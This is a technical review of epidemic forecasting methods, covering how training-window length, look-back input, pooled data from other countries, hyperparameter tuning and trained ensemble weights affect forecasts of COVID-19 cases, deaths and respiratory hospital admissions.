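Forecasts of hospital pressure in England suggest that a single model can make a small ensemble much less accurate. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* measures how each COVID-19 model affected the small ensembles that included it. One experimental growth-rate model, which could behave strangely when growth was near zero, worsened their scores by up to 50% around December, as pressure on hospitals approached its peak. But it performed better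 than average towards the end of the season. Dropping it in December would have avoided the damage but also excluded its best forecasts. A known technical fault is a better reason to remove a model than one bad month.

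## Choosing how much past data to train on

Every forecasting model needs a training window. Older data help to separate the trend from the noise in daily counts, but the epidemic may have changed since then. A short calculation shows how these two effects determine the best window for a simple model, and several experiments show how much the best window differs between models.

### Noise against change

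A simple way to forecast is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the last $n$ daily counts and extend it. The slope of the line estimates the daily growth rate. Suppose each log count has independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, counts typically lie about 10% above or below the underlying curve. Suppose also that the true growth rate changes by a constant $c$ per day.

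Noise gives the estimated slope a variance of $\sigma^2$ divided by the sum of the squared distances of the days from the middle of the window. For $n$ consecutive days that sum is $n(n^2-1)/12$, or roughly $n^3/12$, so the variance is about $12\sigma^2/n^3$. Doubling the window divides the variance by about eight, because there are twice as many days and their squared distances from the middle are about four times as large on average.

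The drift makes the slope out of date. When the growth rate changes steadily, the log counts follow a parabola, and a line fitted to a parabola has the parabola's slope at the middle of the window. That point lies about $n/2$ days before the forecast origin, and the growth rate has changed by $cn/2$ since then. The expected squared error of the slope is the variance plus the square of this error:

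$$E(n)\approx\frac{12\sigma^2}{n^3}+\frac{c^2n^2}{4}$$

The error is smallest where the derivative is zero:

$$-\frac{36\sigma^2}{n^4}+\frac{c^2n}{2}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n^5=\frac{72\sigma^2}{c^2}$$

With $\sigma=0.1$ and $c=0.002$, growth of 5% a day would fall to zero in 25 days. Then $n^5=180{,}000$, and the best window is about 11 days. With $c=0.0005$, the same slowdown takes 100 days and the best window is about 20 days. The drift is a quarter as fast, but the window is only 1.7 times as long because of the fifth root. Both windows are far shorter than the shortest one in Zhao and colleagues' study, which was 124 days.

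The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimated growth rate, in percentage points a day.

| Training window | Fast drift ($c=0.002$) | Slow drift ($c=0.0005$) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2.00 | 1.88 |
| 11 days | 1.45 | 0.99 |
| 14 days | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| 20 days | 2.04 | 0.63 |
| 28 days | 2.81 | 0.74 |
| 56 days | 5.60 | 1.40 |

At the best window, noise always causes 40% of the squared error and drift 60%. Doubling the window divides the noise part by eight and multiplies the drift part by four, so the squared error becomes 0.05 + 2.4 = 2.45 times as large and the root-mean-square error rises by 57%. Halving the window makes the squared error 3.2 + 0.15 = 3.35 times as large and raises the root-mean-square error by 83%, so a window twice the best length is less harmful than one half that length. Small mistakes matter little, since a window 25% too long raises the root-mean-square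 error by only 7%.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only the growth rate at the forecast origin, and the rate keeps changing afterwards. A forecast that holds that rate constant will miss the log count $h$ days ahead by $ch^2/2$, even if the rate is known exactly. With the faster drift, the error is 5% at 7 days and a factor of 2.2 at 28 days. Removing this error requires a model that anticipates the change in growth, whatever the training window.

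The noise in daily counts is also not independent, because reports drop every weekend. An 11-day window contains four days of the week twice and three once, which can tilt the fitted line. A window of whole weeks avoids this imbalance, and based on the table, using 14 days instead of 11 appears to reduce accuracy only slightly.

Smaller places need longer training windows. If chance alone caused the variation, $\sigma$ would be about 0.1 in a place with 100 cases a day and about 0.32 in a place with 10. The best window for the smaller place would be 1.6 times as long, or 18 days instead of 11. Real counts vary more than this, so both windows would be longer in practice.

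The best window length also depends on the number of parameters. In a linear regression with $p$ weights and $n$ observations, uncertainty about the weights adds about $p\sigma^2/n$ to the squared error of a prediction. If the error from outdated data grows with the square of the window length, as it does for the fitted line, the best window length grows with the cube root of $p$. A model with ten times as many weights would then need a window a little over twice as long, and even with that window it would be less accurate unless the extra weights captured something useful.

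A forecaster can also get more observations by pooling regions instead of going further back in time. In McDonald and colleagues' 21-day windows, one region supplies 21 daily observations, but a model that uses the same weights for all 306 regions has 6,426. These carry less information than 6,426 independent observations, because cases in neighbouring regions tend to rise and fall together.

### Sudden changes

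Growth does not always drift. A lockdown, a new variant or a change in testing rules can alter it within days, which economists call a structural break. Suppose that the growth rate changed seven days before the forecast origin and has been constant since. With $\sigma=0.1$, the typical errors in percentage points a day are these:

| Training window | Large break (+5% to −5% a day) | Small break (+5% to +4% a day) |
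|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 14 days | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| 28 days | 8.4 | 0.9 |

After the large break, the 28-day window still shows growth of about 3% a day, although cases have been falling for a week. The fitted slope is a weighted average of the daily growth rates, with the most weight in the middle of the window and very little at the ends. The last seven days therefore get only about 16% of the weight, even though they make up a quarter of the window.

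After the small break, the 14-day window has less than half the error of the 7-day window. It includes data from before the break and so mixes two growth rates, but the bias this adds is smaller than the noise the longer window removes. The best window after a break therefore depends on the size of the break as well as its date.

The forecaster has to estimate the size of the change from the same noisy data. The difference between the slopes of two separate 7-day windows has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so after a week a change of one point would be undetectable, while a change of ten would be obvious. Small changes are the hardest to detect, but they are also the ones where using older data does the least harm.

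### Ten days or several weeks

Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting*, ran ten models on daily US case counts with two kinds of training window. One was always the latest 10 days. The other had a fixed starting date and grew from 30 to 80 days in steps of 10. They tested each kind at six forecast origins in each of three waves. They mainly studied how to weight the models in an ensemble, but they also report each model's scores.

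Both designs included forecasts for the next 10 days. The table shows how much higher or lower the average WIS was with the growing windows than with the 10-day windows, calculated from the study's averages.

| Model | Summer 2020 | Winter 2020/21 | Summer–autumn 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized logistic curve | −73% | −31% | −36% |
| Gompertz curve | −72% | −23% | −35% |
| Richards curve | −64% | −23% | −35% |
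| Holt's linear trend | −45% | −39% | −48% |
| SIR | −43% | +9% | −11% |
| SEIR | −36% | +14% | −14% |
| ARIMA | −16% | +7% | −20% |
| Simple exponential smoothing | +9% | +18% | +18% |
| Random walk with drift | −11% | −3% | +6% |
| Exponential growth | −7% | −1% | +11% |
| Last value (naive) | −2% | +3% | −3% |

The bottom three rows show how much the scores vary for reasons other than window length. The naive forecast uses only the latest count, and the random walk and exponential growth models use only the last seven daily changes, so a longer window adds no data that they use. Their scores still differed by up to 11%, presumably because the two designs forecast different days. Differences of that size in the other rows, such as those for SIR and ARIMA in the winter wave, are therefore weak evidence that window length affects accuracy.

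The three growth curves gained far more than that. Each describes cumulative cases as an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off, and ten days of data rarely show where. Holt's method, which estimates both a level and a trend, also gained a lot. A trend estimated from ten noisy days can be badly wrong. Simple exponential smoothing was the only model to do worse with longer windows in every wave. It estimates no trend and forecasts a flat line at a weighted average of recent counts.

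The best window and the best model therefore depended on each other. With 10 days of data, Holt's method ranked seventh of the ten models in all three waves. With the growing windows, it ranked first in two waves and third in the other. A forecaster who had compared the models only on 10-day windows would have rejected Holt's method and probably chosen exponential smoothing, which ranked first in two waves at that length.

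However, even with 30 to 80 days of data, all three growth curves had a higher (worse) WIS than the naive forecast in every wave. Karami and colleagues averaged over all the growing windows, so we can't tell from their figures whether 30 days would have been better than 80.

### Giving old data less weight

A fixed training window weights every day inside it equally and ignores everything earlier. A forecaster can instead reduce the weight of older observations gradually, multiplying it by a constant $a$, slightly below 1, for every day of age. With $a=0.9$, yesterday's count has 90% of today's weight and the count from a week ago has about 48%.

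For estimating an average, such weights work much like a cut-off. The effective number of observations is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Over a long series this is $(1+a)/(1-a)$, or 19 for $a=0.9$, and the average age of the data is $a/(1-a)$, or 9 days. A plain 19-day window has the same effective size and average age. The trade-off between noise and change therefore remains, but weighting prevents a forecast from jumping when one unusual day drops out of the window.

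Rama and colleagues used weights that decline more slowly. The latest week has weight 1, the one before it ½, then ⅓, and so on back to the start of the data. They compared this scheme with an unweighted window of the last five weeks, using deaths in London's first COVID-19 wave. They varied only the training window and its weights. The table shows errors relative to a last-value baseline, averaged over horizons of one to four weeks.

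| Model | Training data | Relative WIS | Relative MAE | Counts inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | last 5 weeks | 2.21 | 2.26 | 62% |
| Neural network | all, weighted | 2.63 | 2.53 | 39% |
| Mechanistic | last 5 weeks | 3.84 | 3.51 | 36% |
| Mechanistic | all, weighted | 3.88 | 3.58 | 44% |

The short training window lowered the neural network's WIS by 16%. The reduction was 26% one week ahead and 12% four weeks ahead, which is consistent with the window mainly affecting how well the model describes the present. Part of the overall improvement came from better prediction intervals, since the MAE fell by only 11%. Window length made almost no difference for the mechanistic model, whose RMSE was slightly higher with the short window.

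Both models assume a constant $R_0$, although a lockdown began in London on 23 March 2020. When trained on all the data, each model has to fit one value to both the growth before the lockdown and the decline after it. A five-week window avoids this problem once it no longer includes the growth period. The mechanistic model may have gained less from the shorter window because its simulation had to begin within 90 days before the window, whereas the neural network could place the five weeks anywhere in a year-long epidemic.

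Training on five weeks differs less from training on the full history than the lengths suggest, because the full history is weighted towards recent weeks. With 20 weeks of data, the declining weights give 63% of the total to the last five weeks, and the effective size is about eight equally weighted weeks. The average age of the data is 4.6 weeks, compared with 3.6 for a plain window of the same effective size, so the weighting relies on older data for the same noise reduction. Length and weighting changed together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. Even with the better window, both models were at least twice as inaccurate as repeating the last value.

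### Six months or a year

Much longer windows make sense when the process being modelled changes slowly. Tang, Rumack and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams*, present Delphi-RF, a regression model that predicts what a recently reported figure will be after corrections. It doesn't forecast future cases, but models that do can use its output. They compared training windows of 180 and 365 days. The table gives the approximate percentage error for the earliest reports.

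| Data | 180 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases, Massachusetts | 13.0% | 15.6% |
| COVID-19 insurance claims, count | 25.7% | 22.7% |
| COVID-19 insurance claims, share of all claims | 16.8% | 15.0% |
| Positive antigen tests, share of all tests | 6.9% | 6.0% |

The longer window was better for three of the four series, and the shorter one for Massachusetts cases. Tang and colleagues conclude that the two windows perform similarly overall. They found that a year of data helped in some places and periods, such as on certain dates in Florida and New Jersey, as long as reporting habits were stable. When those habits changed, old data could make the predictions worse. Accuracy fell during the Omicron wave, when the surge disrupted reporting in ways absent from the training data.

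These differences are small compared with the gain from using the model at all. For the claims share, using the recent reports without adjustment gave an error of about 57%. The model reduced that error by about 40 percentage points, while the choice of window changed it by about 2.

The experiment also shows that a training window may end well before the present. Delphi-RF can train only on figures whose corrections are largely complete. Insurance claims take 60 days to reach that point, so a 180-day window covers roughly days 60 to 240 before the present. Waiting longer would give more accurate targets but older examples. Any model trained directly to predict 28 days ahead has the same problem. Its newest training example pairs today's count with inputs from 28 days ago, so it cannot yet have learned from any change since then in how inputs relate to later counts.

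#### Weighting by similarity

Delphi-RF weights its training data by how closely conditions then resemble conditions now, and not by age. The weight of a past observation is

$$w=\exp(-\gamma\,D_{\text{level}}\,D_{\text{trend}})$$

where $D_{\text{level}}$ is the difference in the logarithm of disease activity and $D_{\text{trend}}$ is the difference in its change over a week. The forecaster sets $\gamma$. In principle this lets a model use last winter's surge during this winter's and play down the summer between them, which no cut-off date can do.

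The effect is mild at the study's standard setting of $\gamma=0.1$. If activity is now doubling each week, a past day when it was a tenth as high and halving each week differs by 2.3 in level and 1.4 in trend, but still keeps 73% of the full weight. Because the formula multiplies these differences, a past day with exactly the same level keeps its full weight, however different its trend.

Tang and colleagues held the window at 180 days and varied $\gamma$ and two other settings one at a time. In most series, accuracy depended little on $\gamma$ or on the strength of the penalty for large regression weights. Massachusetts cases were sensitive to both, because nearly all corrections there arrive within a week and the model has to capture a sharp pattern. The third setting controls whether the model trains on reports of slightly different ages together. Combining them improved predictions for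 the earliest reports of slowly corrected data but worsened predictions for quickly corrected data. The best settings, like the best window, depended on how each series behaved.

Computing time can also limit the training window. Doubling the window to a year less than doubled Delphi-RF's running time. With 180 days of insurance claims data, Epinowcast, a more elaborate Bayesian model for the same task, took about 40 minutes per state and date. It was impractical with 365 days.

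### Experiments on the look-back input

Several studies that report a best "window" or "input length" varied the length of the look-back input and kept the training window fixed. In *A seq2seq model to forecast the COVID-19 cases*, Zhang-James, Hess and colleagues (2021) built a neural network that forecasts cases and deaths in US counties for the next 30 days. They tried inputs of 60, 90 and 120 days, tuned the network's other settings for each length, and found the lowest validation error with 90. For all three lengths, the training data went back to each county's first reported case.

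A training example with a 90-day input and a 30-day output requires 120 days of a county's history, and longer inputs leave fewer examples. A county with 250 days of data provides 161 overlapping examples with 60-day inputs but only 101 with 120-day inputs, so the longest input may have done worse partly because the network had fewer training examples.

Zhang-James and colleagues also chose the input length by validating on a random set of counties rather than on a later period. These counties went through the same national waves on the same dates as the training counties, so the input length that worked best for them may not be the best for predicting the next month.

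For influenza, much longer inputs can help. *Epidemiology-informed Graph Neural Network for Heterogeneity-aware Epidemic Forecasting* (Zheng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested inputs of 20 to 60 weeks for a network that links regions with similar transmission. Forecasts for Japanese prefectures improved steadily as the input grew, and those for US states were best at 60 weeks. Input length made little difference for ten larger US regions. An input of more than 52 weeks includes the same point in the previous season, which may explain part of the gain, but there is no previous season early in a new pandemic.

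### Using data from other places

A forecaster with a short local history can also train on data from epidemics in other places. This reduces noise without adding older data, but it introduces a different bias because testing, behaviour and immunity vary between places.

Komodromos, Malialis and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Country Learning for National Infectious Disease Forecasting Using European Data*, tested this for daily COVID-19 cases in Cyprus. They used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and a Transformer, the same type of neural network as ACTS. They trained these models on data from either Cyprus alone or Cyprus and other European countries together. Both models forecast the next seven days from the latest 14, so only the training data varied. The table shows their MAPE for three separate test periods, alongside that of the best of four simple methods, which used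 only Cypriot data.

| Test period | Best simple method | XGBoost, Cyprus | XGBoost, all countries | Transformer, Cyprus | Transformer, all countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large wave of 2022 and after | 31.2% | 27.4% | 24.5% | 32.4% | 24.1% |
| Low activity | 22.1% | 25.3% | 19.2% | 28.7% | 19.6% |
| End of the series | 24.5% | 25.1% | 20.3% | 30.5% | 21.4% |

Pooling data from all countries lowered the error in all six comparisons, by 11 to 24% for XGBoost and by 26 to 32% for the Transformer, and made both models more accurate than every simple method. When trained on Cyprus alone, the Transformer was less accurate than the best simple method in all three periods, and XGBoost in two, so a forecaster who tested them only on national data would have had good reason to reject them.

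Training on similar countries did not reliably give better forecasts than training on all of them. Komodromos and colleagues sorted the countries by how closely their case curves had followed that of Cyprus. In the first test period, XGBoost's MAE was 352 cases a day with the similar countries, 423 with the dissimilar ones and 361 with all. The Transformer's MAE was lower with the dissimilar countries (372) than with the similar ones (408). A country whose waves come at other times has a low correlation with Cyprus, but its data may still show how a wave rises and falls.

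The best look-back length also depended on the amount of training data. Both models had their lowest MAE with 7 days of input when trained on Cypriot data alone, and with 14 days when trained on data from all countries. A longer input gives the model more relationships to learn, and the pooled data apparently contained enough examples to learn them.

The study covers only one target country, and its data preparation may make the forecasts look better than they would have been in real time. Where a country reported only weekly, the researchers spread each total evenly over the preceding days, so Tuesday's count could include cases not reported until Sunday. They also did not compare shorter and longer histories within the pool, so it is unclear whether recent data from many countries would have been enough.

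#### Pretrained models

In pretraining, a developer trains a model once on a large collection of other series, and the forecaster then applies it to local data with little or no further training. Albrecht and colleagues tried one such model, the general forecasting model Chronos, on Auckland's hospital admissions. The collection can also consist of simulations. Rama and colleagues trained their neural network once, on simulated epidemics with 1,089 combinations of $R_0$ and the delay in reporting deaths. For each forecast, they then estimated only $R_0$, the delay, and the point the epidemic had reached from the London data, so five weekly counts can be enough to fit the model.

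The pretraining data determine what the model can represent. On new simulated epidemics that followed the same rules as the pretraining data, with fairly high noise added, the network's WIS was 66 to 79% below the baseline's. In London, where people changed their behaviour partway through the wave, the network's WIS was more than twice the baseline's with either training window. More simulations of the same kind would not have helped, because none contained a lockdown.

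## Tuning the hyperparameters

In Zhao and colleagues' study, tuning affected forecast accuracy less than model choice or training-window length did. That result is an average, which can hide large differences between models. How much a forecaster gains from tuning depends on how good the default settings are and whether the weeks used for tuning resemble the weeks being forecast.

### What the settings change

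In a SARIMA model, the amount of differencing often has the largest effect at long horizons, because it determines where the forecast goes once recent fluctuations have faded. Suppose that a town without a weekly pattern had 200 cases yesterday and 220 today, and that its average over the training window was 120. With no autoregressive or error terms, the forecasts are these:

| Differencing | 1 day ahead | 7 days ahead | 28 days ahead |
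|---|---|---|---|
| $d=0$ | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| $d=1$ | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| $d=2$ | 240 | 360 | 780 |

With $d=0$ the forecast is the past average, with $d=1$ it is the latest count, and with $d=2$ it extends the latest daily change indefinitely. Zhao and colleagues' grid went up to $d=2$ with $D=2$, which lets the forecast follow a cubic curve. Some of those combinations probably produced very inaccurate 28-day forecasts.

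The autoregressive orders matter less at long horizons. An extra lag lets the model follow a more complicated pattern but adds a weight to estimate, so the best order depends on the length of the training window. By the approximation used for training windows, four unnecessary weights add about 7% of the noise variance to the squared error with 56 days of data, but only about 1% with a year.

Regression models with many inputs usually include a penalty on large weights, and the strength of that penalty, $\lambda$, is a hyperparameter. With one input $x$ and one output $y$, the most common version gives the weight

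$$\hat\phi=\frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2+\lambda}.$$

In the earlier SARIMA example, the unpenalised weight was 0.8 and the forecast for day 121 was 252 cases. A penalty equal to $\sum x^2$ halves the weight to 0.4 and lowers the forecast to 236. With a very large penalty, the forecast is 220, the count from a week earlier. A stronger penalty thus moves this model towards the naive forecast, which may be sensible when data are scarce.

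Neural networks have more settings, and some of them partly substitute for one another. Suppose the same single weight starts at zero, its best value is 0.8, and each training step changes it by $\eta\,(0.8-\phi)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta=0.1$, the weight reaches 0.52 after 10 steps and 0.80 after 50. Stopping after 10 steps gives a forecast of 241 for day 121, so a short training run has much the same effect as a moderate penalty. With $\eta=2.1$, each step overshoots by more than the last, and training fails. The learning rate and the number of epochs therefore need tuning together.

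A wider network can represent more complicated patterns, but the number of weights grows quickly. Widening two connected layers from 16 to 32 units each raises the number of weights between them from 256 to 1,024. Dropout, which randomly switches off a share of the units at each training step, makes it harder for the network to memorise its training data.

In *Deep learning framework for epidemiological forecasting*, De Souza, Mendes and colleagues (2023) tried dropout rates of 5% and 10% in networks that forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths in the Brazilian state of Pará. They also stopped training once the error on the training data had failed to improve for five epochs. This saves time but offers little protection against overfitting, because the training error keeps falling as a network memorises its training data. To detect overfitting, the forecaster has to monitor the error on held-out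 data.

### Fixed epidemiological constants

In a compartmental model, the modeller often fixes the incubation and infectious periods and estimates the reproduction number. These constants may have almost no effect on a forecast until transmission changes. In the SEIR model, when the susceptible share is roughly constant, the daily growth rate $r$ satisfies

$$(1+r\,t_{\text{inc}})(1+r\,t_{\text{inf}})=R_0S.$$

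Suppose cases are growing by 5% a day. A modeller who sets the latent and infectious periods to 3 days each estimates $R_0S$ at 1.32. Another, who sets them to 5 and 10 days, estimates it at 1.88. Both models fit the data and forecast the same continued growth. If a new restriction then cuts contacts by 30%, the first model forecasts a decline of 1.3% a day and the second forecasts growth of 2.0% a day. Tuning on the weeks before the restriction could not have shown which periods were better.

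In *Fast and Accurate Forecasting of COVID-19 Deaths Using the SIkJα Model*, Srivastava, Xu and Prasanna (2020) report a similar lack of sensitivity. Their model simplifies the transmission equations so that linear regression can estimate the rates. One of its constants depends mainly on the share of infections that the authorities detect. Varying it within the range they considered plausible, from one in 40 to one in 20, made no significant difference to short-term forecasts, presumably because the fitted transmission rates compensated.

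The model also groups recent cases into $k$ blocks of $J$ days, each with its own transmission rate. Srivastava and colleagues tuned $k$ and $J$ separately for each US state. They set a minimum of seven days per block to smooth out the weekly reporting cycle and limited the blocks to about two weeks in total, which left fewer than ten combinations. For deaths, they kept the equivalent settings fixed because re-tuning them every time brought no significant improvement.

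Two further hyperparameters of this model are the rate at which older case data lose weight and the length of the period used to fit death rates, set at 50 days. Both are choices about the training window, so a study that counts them as tuning will find that tuning matters more and the window less.

### A tuning run, step by step

A forecaster can tune a model in real time by scoring every configuration on earlier forecast origins and using the best one for the next forecast. Suppose a town's forecaster predicts the next seven days every Monday and is choosing between three autoregressive orders. The table gives invented MAE values for this example, in which growth speeds up soon after day 99.

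| Forecast origin | $p=1$ (default) | $p=2$ | $p=4$ | Order chosen | Error of the chosen order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 92 | 20 | 18 | 30 | | |
| Day 99 | 22 | 19 | 24 | | |
| Day 106 | 24 | 26 | 18 | $p=2$ | 26 |
| Day 113 | 28 | 33 | 19 | $p=2$ | 33 |
| Day 120 | 29 | 34 | 20 | $p=4$ | 20 |

On day 106, the forecaster can score the forecasts made on days 92 and 99. Their average errors are 21 for $p=1$, 18.5 for $p=2$ and 27 for $p=4$, so the forecaster uses $p=2$. A week later, $p=2$ still has the lowest average over three forecast dates. $p=4$ doesn't have the lowest average until day 120, when its average is 22.75.

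Over the last three origins, the tuned forecasts had an average error of 26.3, about 2% lower than the default's 27. A researcher who chose the best order for those weeks in hindsight, $p=4$, would report an error of 19 and a reduction of 30%, which no forecaster could have achieved at the time.

The forecaster could instead have judged each order only by its latest completed forecast. That rule switches to $p=4$ a week earlier and lowers the average error to 21.7. In a calmer month, though, it would often switch orders because of noise. A longer validation period reduces the effect of noise but responds more slowly to change, just as a longer training window does.

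Srivastava and colleagues chose their settings for cases by the RMSE on the last seven days of the training data, which is very little evidence. If daily errors are independent and roughly normal, an RMSE estimated from seven of them has a standard error of about 27%. Comparisons between settings are more precise, because all are tested on the same seven days, but a lead of a few per cent would still be weak evidence that one setting is better. The search was small enough to choose the settings for all the states in 2.8 seconds on a two-core desktop computer.

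### Tuned and default settings in Auckland

The clearest comparison of tuned and default settings is Albrecht and colleagues' Auckland study, which used the daily tuning procedure described earlier. Its data are daily hospital admissions for severe respiratory infections of any cause before the COVID-19 pandemic, with 152 counts for each winter from 2012 to 2019. The hospitals paused this surveillance in summer, so the researchers filled the gaps with zeros and left the summers out of the scores. They evaluated forecasts up to 21 days ahead for the winters from 2014 onwards, mainly by MAPE.

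The effect of tuning depended heavily on the model. DeepAR, a recurrent neural network that processes a series one day at a time and outputs a probability distribution, had much lower errors after tuning. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a larger network that learns which inputs and past days to emphasise, improved only on forecasts one day ahead. Results were similar whether error was measured by MAE or RMSE.

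After tuning, DeepAR was only very slightly more accurate than the untuned transformer. The best version of DeepAR also used admissions by age group, which improved it slightly, while the transformer did well with total admissions alone. A forecaster using the transformer could have skipped most of the demanding search, but keeping DeepAR's defaults would have lost a lot of accuracy. The experiment therefore measures the quality of each model's default settings as much as the value of tuning.

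The exception, at one day ahead, is also the least useful for planning. Albrecht and colleagues forecast a seven-day trailing average, so tomorrow's value shares six of its seven days with today's. At seven days ahead, the two averages share no days, and the transformer's default settings were good enough.

DeepAR's prediction intervals were so wide that they often did not show whether admissions would rise or fall. The transformer's intervals were narrower and more useful, although they contained the outcome about 10% less often than they should have. Ranking settings by point error does not test the intervals, so a forecaster who needs them should tune on a score that does, such as the WIS.

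Most of the machine-learning models beat two seasonal baselines when forecasting seven or more days ahead in every year except 2014. One baseline repeated the value from the same day of the previous year, and the other averaged that day over all previous years. Neither used the current level of admissions, so they were easier to beat than a last-value forecast when a winter was unusually mild or severe. At two and three weeks ahead, even the chosen models had a negative $R^2$ in some winters, meaning that predicting that winter's average every day would have given a smaller squared error.

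#### Automatic combination and a pretrained model

Albrecht and colleagues also tried automated machine learning (AutoML), in which software fits several models and weights them by their performance on validation data. The models included the Temporal Fusion Transformer, but the combined forecast was no better than the transformer alone. They attribute this to overfitting, since the weights suited the validation data but not the later test data. One possible cause is that the software scored each model by its average error over all 21 days, although errors one day ahead and three weeks ahead differed greatly.

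The comparison was not quite even. The AutoML software ran with default settings and its own internal validation because it could not efficiently use the daily procedure that the researchers applied to the individual models. A combination weighted using many more forecast origins might have done better.

Chronos, the pretrained model in this study, was not among the best overall. It did very well one and seven days ahead in 2014, when the other models had the least local data to train on. Pretraining should help most in that situation, but one winter is little evidence. The same group, Albrecht, Kim and colleagues, later studied hospital admissions in *How does a GPT perform in Forecasting Severe Respiratory Disease Hospitalizations?* and found that one of the largest early pretrained forecasting models did worse than simple linear models and even naive forecasts. A pretrained model avoids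 the work of local tuning, but it may still suit the data poorly.

### When tuning makes forecasts worse

Small places have too little data to tune their own hyperparameters. Srivastava and colleagues found that choosing hyperparameters separately for regions with few infections could lead to overfitting. For more than 3,000 US counties, they therefore gave each county its state's hyperparameters and estimated only the transmission and death rates locally. This compromise is useful because the hyperparameters come from larger counts, while the fitted rates can still reflect a local outbreak.

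A long validation period does not help if the next season is different. In *Integrating nowcasts into an ensemble of data-driven forecasting models for SARI hospitalizations*, Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle (2026) forecast German hospital admissions for severe respiratory infections one to four weeks ahead. They tuned two machine-learning models on past seasons: LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, and TSMixer, a neural network. They first tried random combinations of settings, then ran a full grid search over the ranges that had worked best. Their third model, hhh4, is a seasonal regression on past counts and needs no validation period.

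The test season, from November 2023 to September 2024, had two peaks close together, unlike any earlier season. Admissions among people aged 15 to 34 also stayed high through spring and summer. Both tuned models kept forecasting a fall to the usual level in this age group, whereas hhh4 adapted. But the tuned models better followed the steep fall after the second peak for people over 80 and for the national total. Over all ages combined, the three models were about equally accurate.

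Wolffram and colleagues suggest that the machine-learning models overfitted historical patterns. Tuning may have contributed, since a validation period with regular seasons favours settings that rely on that regularity. But a flexible model trained on the same seasons might have overfitted with its default settings too, and they did not compare tuned and default settings.

The researchers tested one of the tuned choices on the new season. The search had selected data on visits to general practitioners as an input for LightGBM but not for TSMixer. In the test season, LightGBM was equally accurate without these data, while TSMixer was substantially less accurate with them. The researchers retuned the other settings for each model with and without the data, so neither version had to use settings chosen for the other.

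Changing a simple model's structure had a larger effect. Wolffram and colleagues also fitted a basic autoregression with no seasonal terms and Poisson noise, which assumes that the variance equals the mean. It did worse than both naive baselines. After they allowed for greater variance and added a yearly cycle, it performed about as well as hhh4. These changes could count as tuning, but many researchers would call the result a different model, so the measured importance of tuning depends on which definition a study uses.

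#### Unstable fits

Training a neural network starts from random weights, so the same settings can produce different forecasts on different runs. This variation adds to the noise that makes the best-scoring of many equally good settings look better than it is. Averaging each setting's error over ten runs reduces this part of the noise by about two-thirds. Wolffram and colleagues trained each of their machine-learning models from ten random starts and averaged the forecasts, which also makes the final forecast depend less on any single start.

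Tuning by hand carries the same risk, and readers usually cannot tell how many settings the researchers tried. In *A novel bidirectional LSTM deep learning approach for COVID-19 forecasting*, Aung, Pang and colleagues (2023) tuned a recurrent network by trial and error to forecast daily cases 14 days ahead in 190 countries. They chose a learning rate of 0.1, ten times the highest rate in Zhao and colleagues' grid for ACTS.

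Aung and colleagues tuned their networks by trial and error. They trained a separate network for each country on less than a year of data, which left little to tune on. In the median country, the network had an MAE of 157 cases a day, or 150 with fewer input variables, while an ARIMA model that used only past cases had an MAE of 130. In the worst country, the network did better, with an MAE of about 44,000 against 88,000 for ARIMA. Aung and colleagues don't report errors for default settings, so tuning may have helped, though not enough to match ARIMA in a typical country.

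### Training the weights of an ensemble

A forecaster who combines several models can also tune the combination, by giving more weight to models with a good record. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, tested this on the US hub's state forecasts. They calculated the weight of model $m$ from $r_m$, its relative WIS over recent weeks:

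$$w_m=\frac{e^{-\theta r_m}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta r_j}}$$

The number $\theta$ controls how strongly past performance affects the weights. For three models with a relative WIS of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the weights are these:

| $\theta$ | Model with 0.6 | Model with 0.8 | Model with 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 20 | 98% | 2% | under 0.1% |

Each week, Ray and colleagues tried a range of values for $\theta$ and kept the one that would have given the ensemble the lowest WIS over the training window. They developed the method on forecasts from late July 2020 through April 2021, when weighted ensembles beat equally weighted ones for both cases and deaths. They then chose a final design, which combined the ten best models of the previous 12 weeks, and tested it on new forecasts from 3 May 2021 to 14 March 2022.

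Training the weights still helped for deaths. The weighted median beat the equally weighted median of all models in nearly every week, and the hub adopted it for its official death forecasts in November 2021. For cases, the weighted median did worse, with an average WIS about 2,390 cases higher than that of the equally weighted median. Nine months of apparent success across all the states was not enough to show that the method would keep working.

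The difference came from how stable the models were. For deaths, UMass-MechBayes and Karlen-pypm were consistently good, so their past scores were a useful guide. For cases, the weighted ensemble had relied on LNQ-ens1. After that team withdrew, much of the weight moved to Karlen-pypm, the only model to forecast rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave. A few weeks later, as the wave began to subside, Karlen-pypm still forecast growth and had the worst score. In the Omicron wave, the ensemble similarly gave JHUAPL-Bucky more weight just as its forecasts were getting worse.

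#### How much history to use for the weights

During development, Ray and colleagues compared training windows of 4, 8 and 12 weeks with the full history of forecasts. Windows of 8 to 12 weeks seemed slightly better, but the difference was small and inconsistent. A very short window leaves few completed forecasts to train on. With a four-week window, only one week's four-week-ahead forecasts have complete outcomes. Using the same weights at every horizon reduces this problem, because shorter-range forecasts also help set the weights.

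More flexible weights did not consistently improve forecasts. For cases, separate weights for each horizon made forecasts slightly better at one and two weeks but slightly worse at three and four. Separate weights for each quantile worsened the average WIS and made the prediction intervals too narrow.

In Europe, the same weighted ensembles did worse than the equally weighted median for both cases and deaths. This may be partly because about half of the European models covered only a few countries, so taking the ten best models overall left some countries with very few forecasts to combine. The result for deaths shows that a method tuned in one hub may not suit another, even for the same disease and target.

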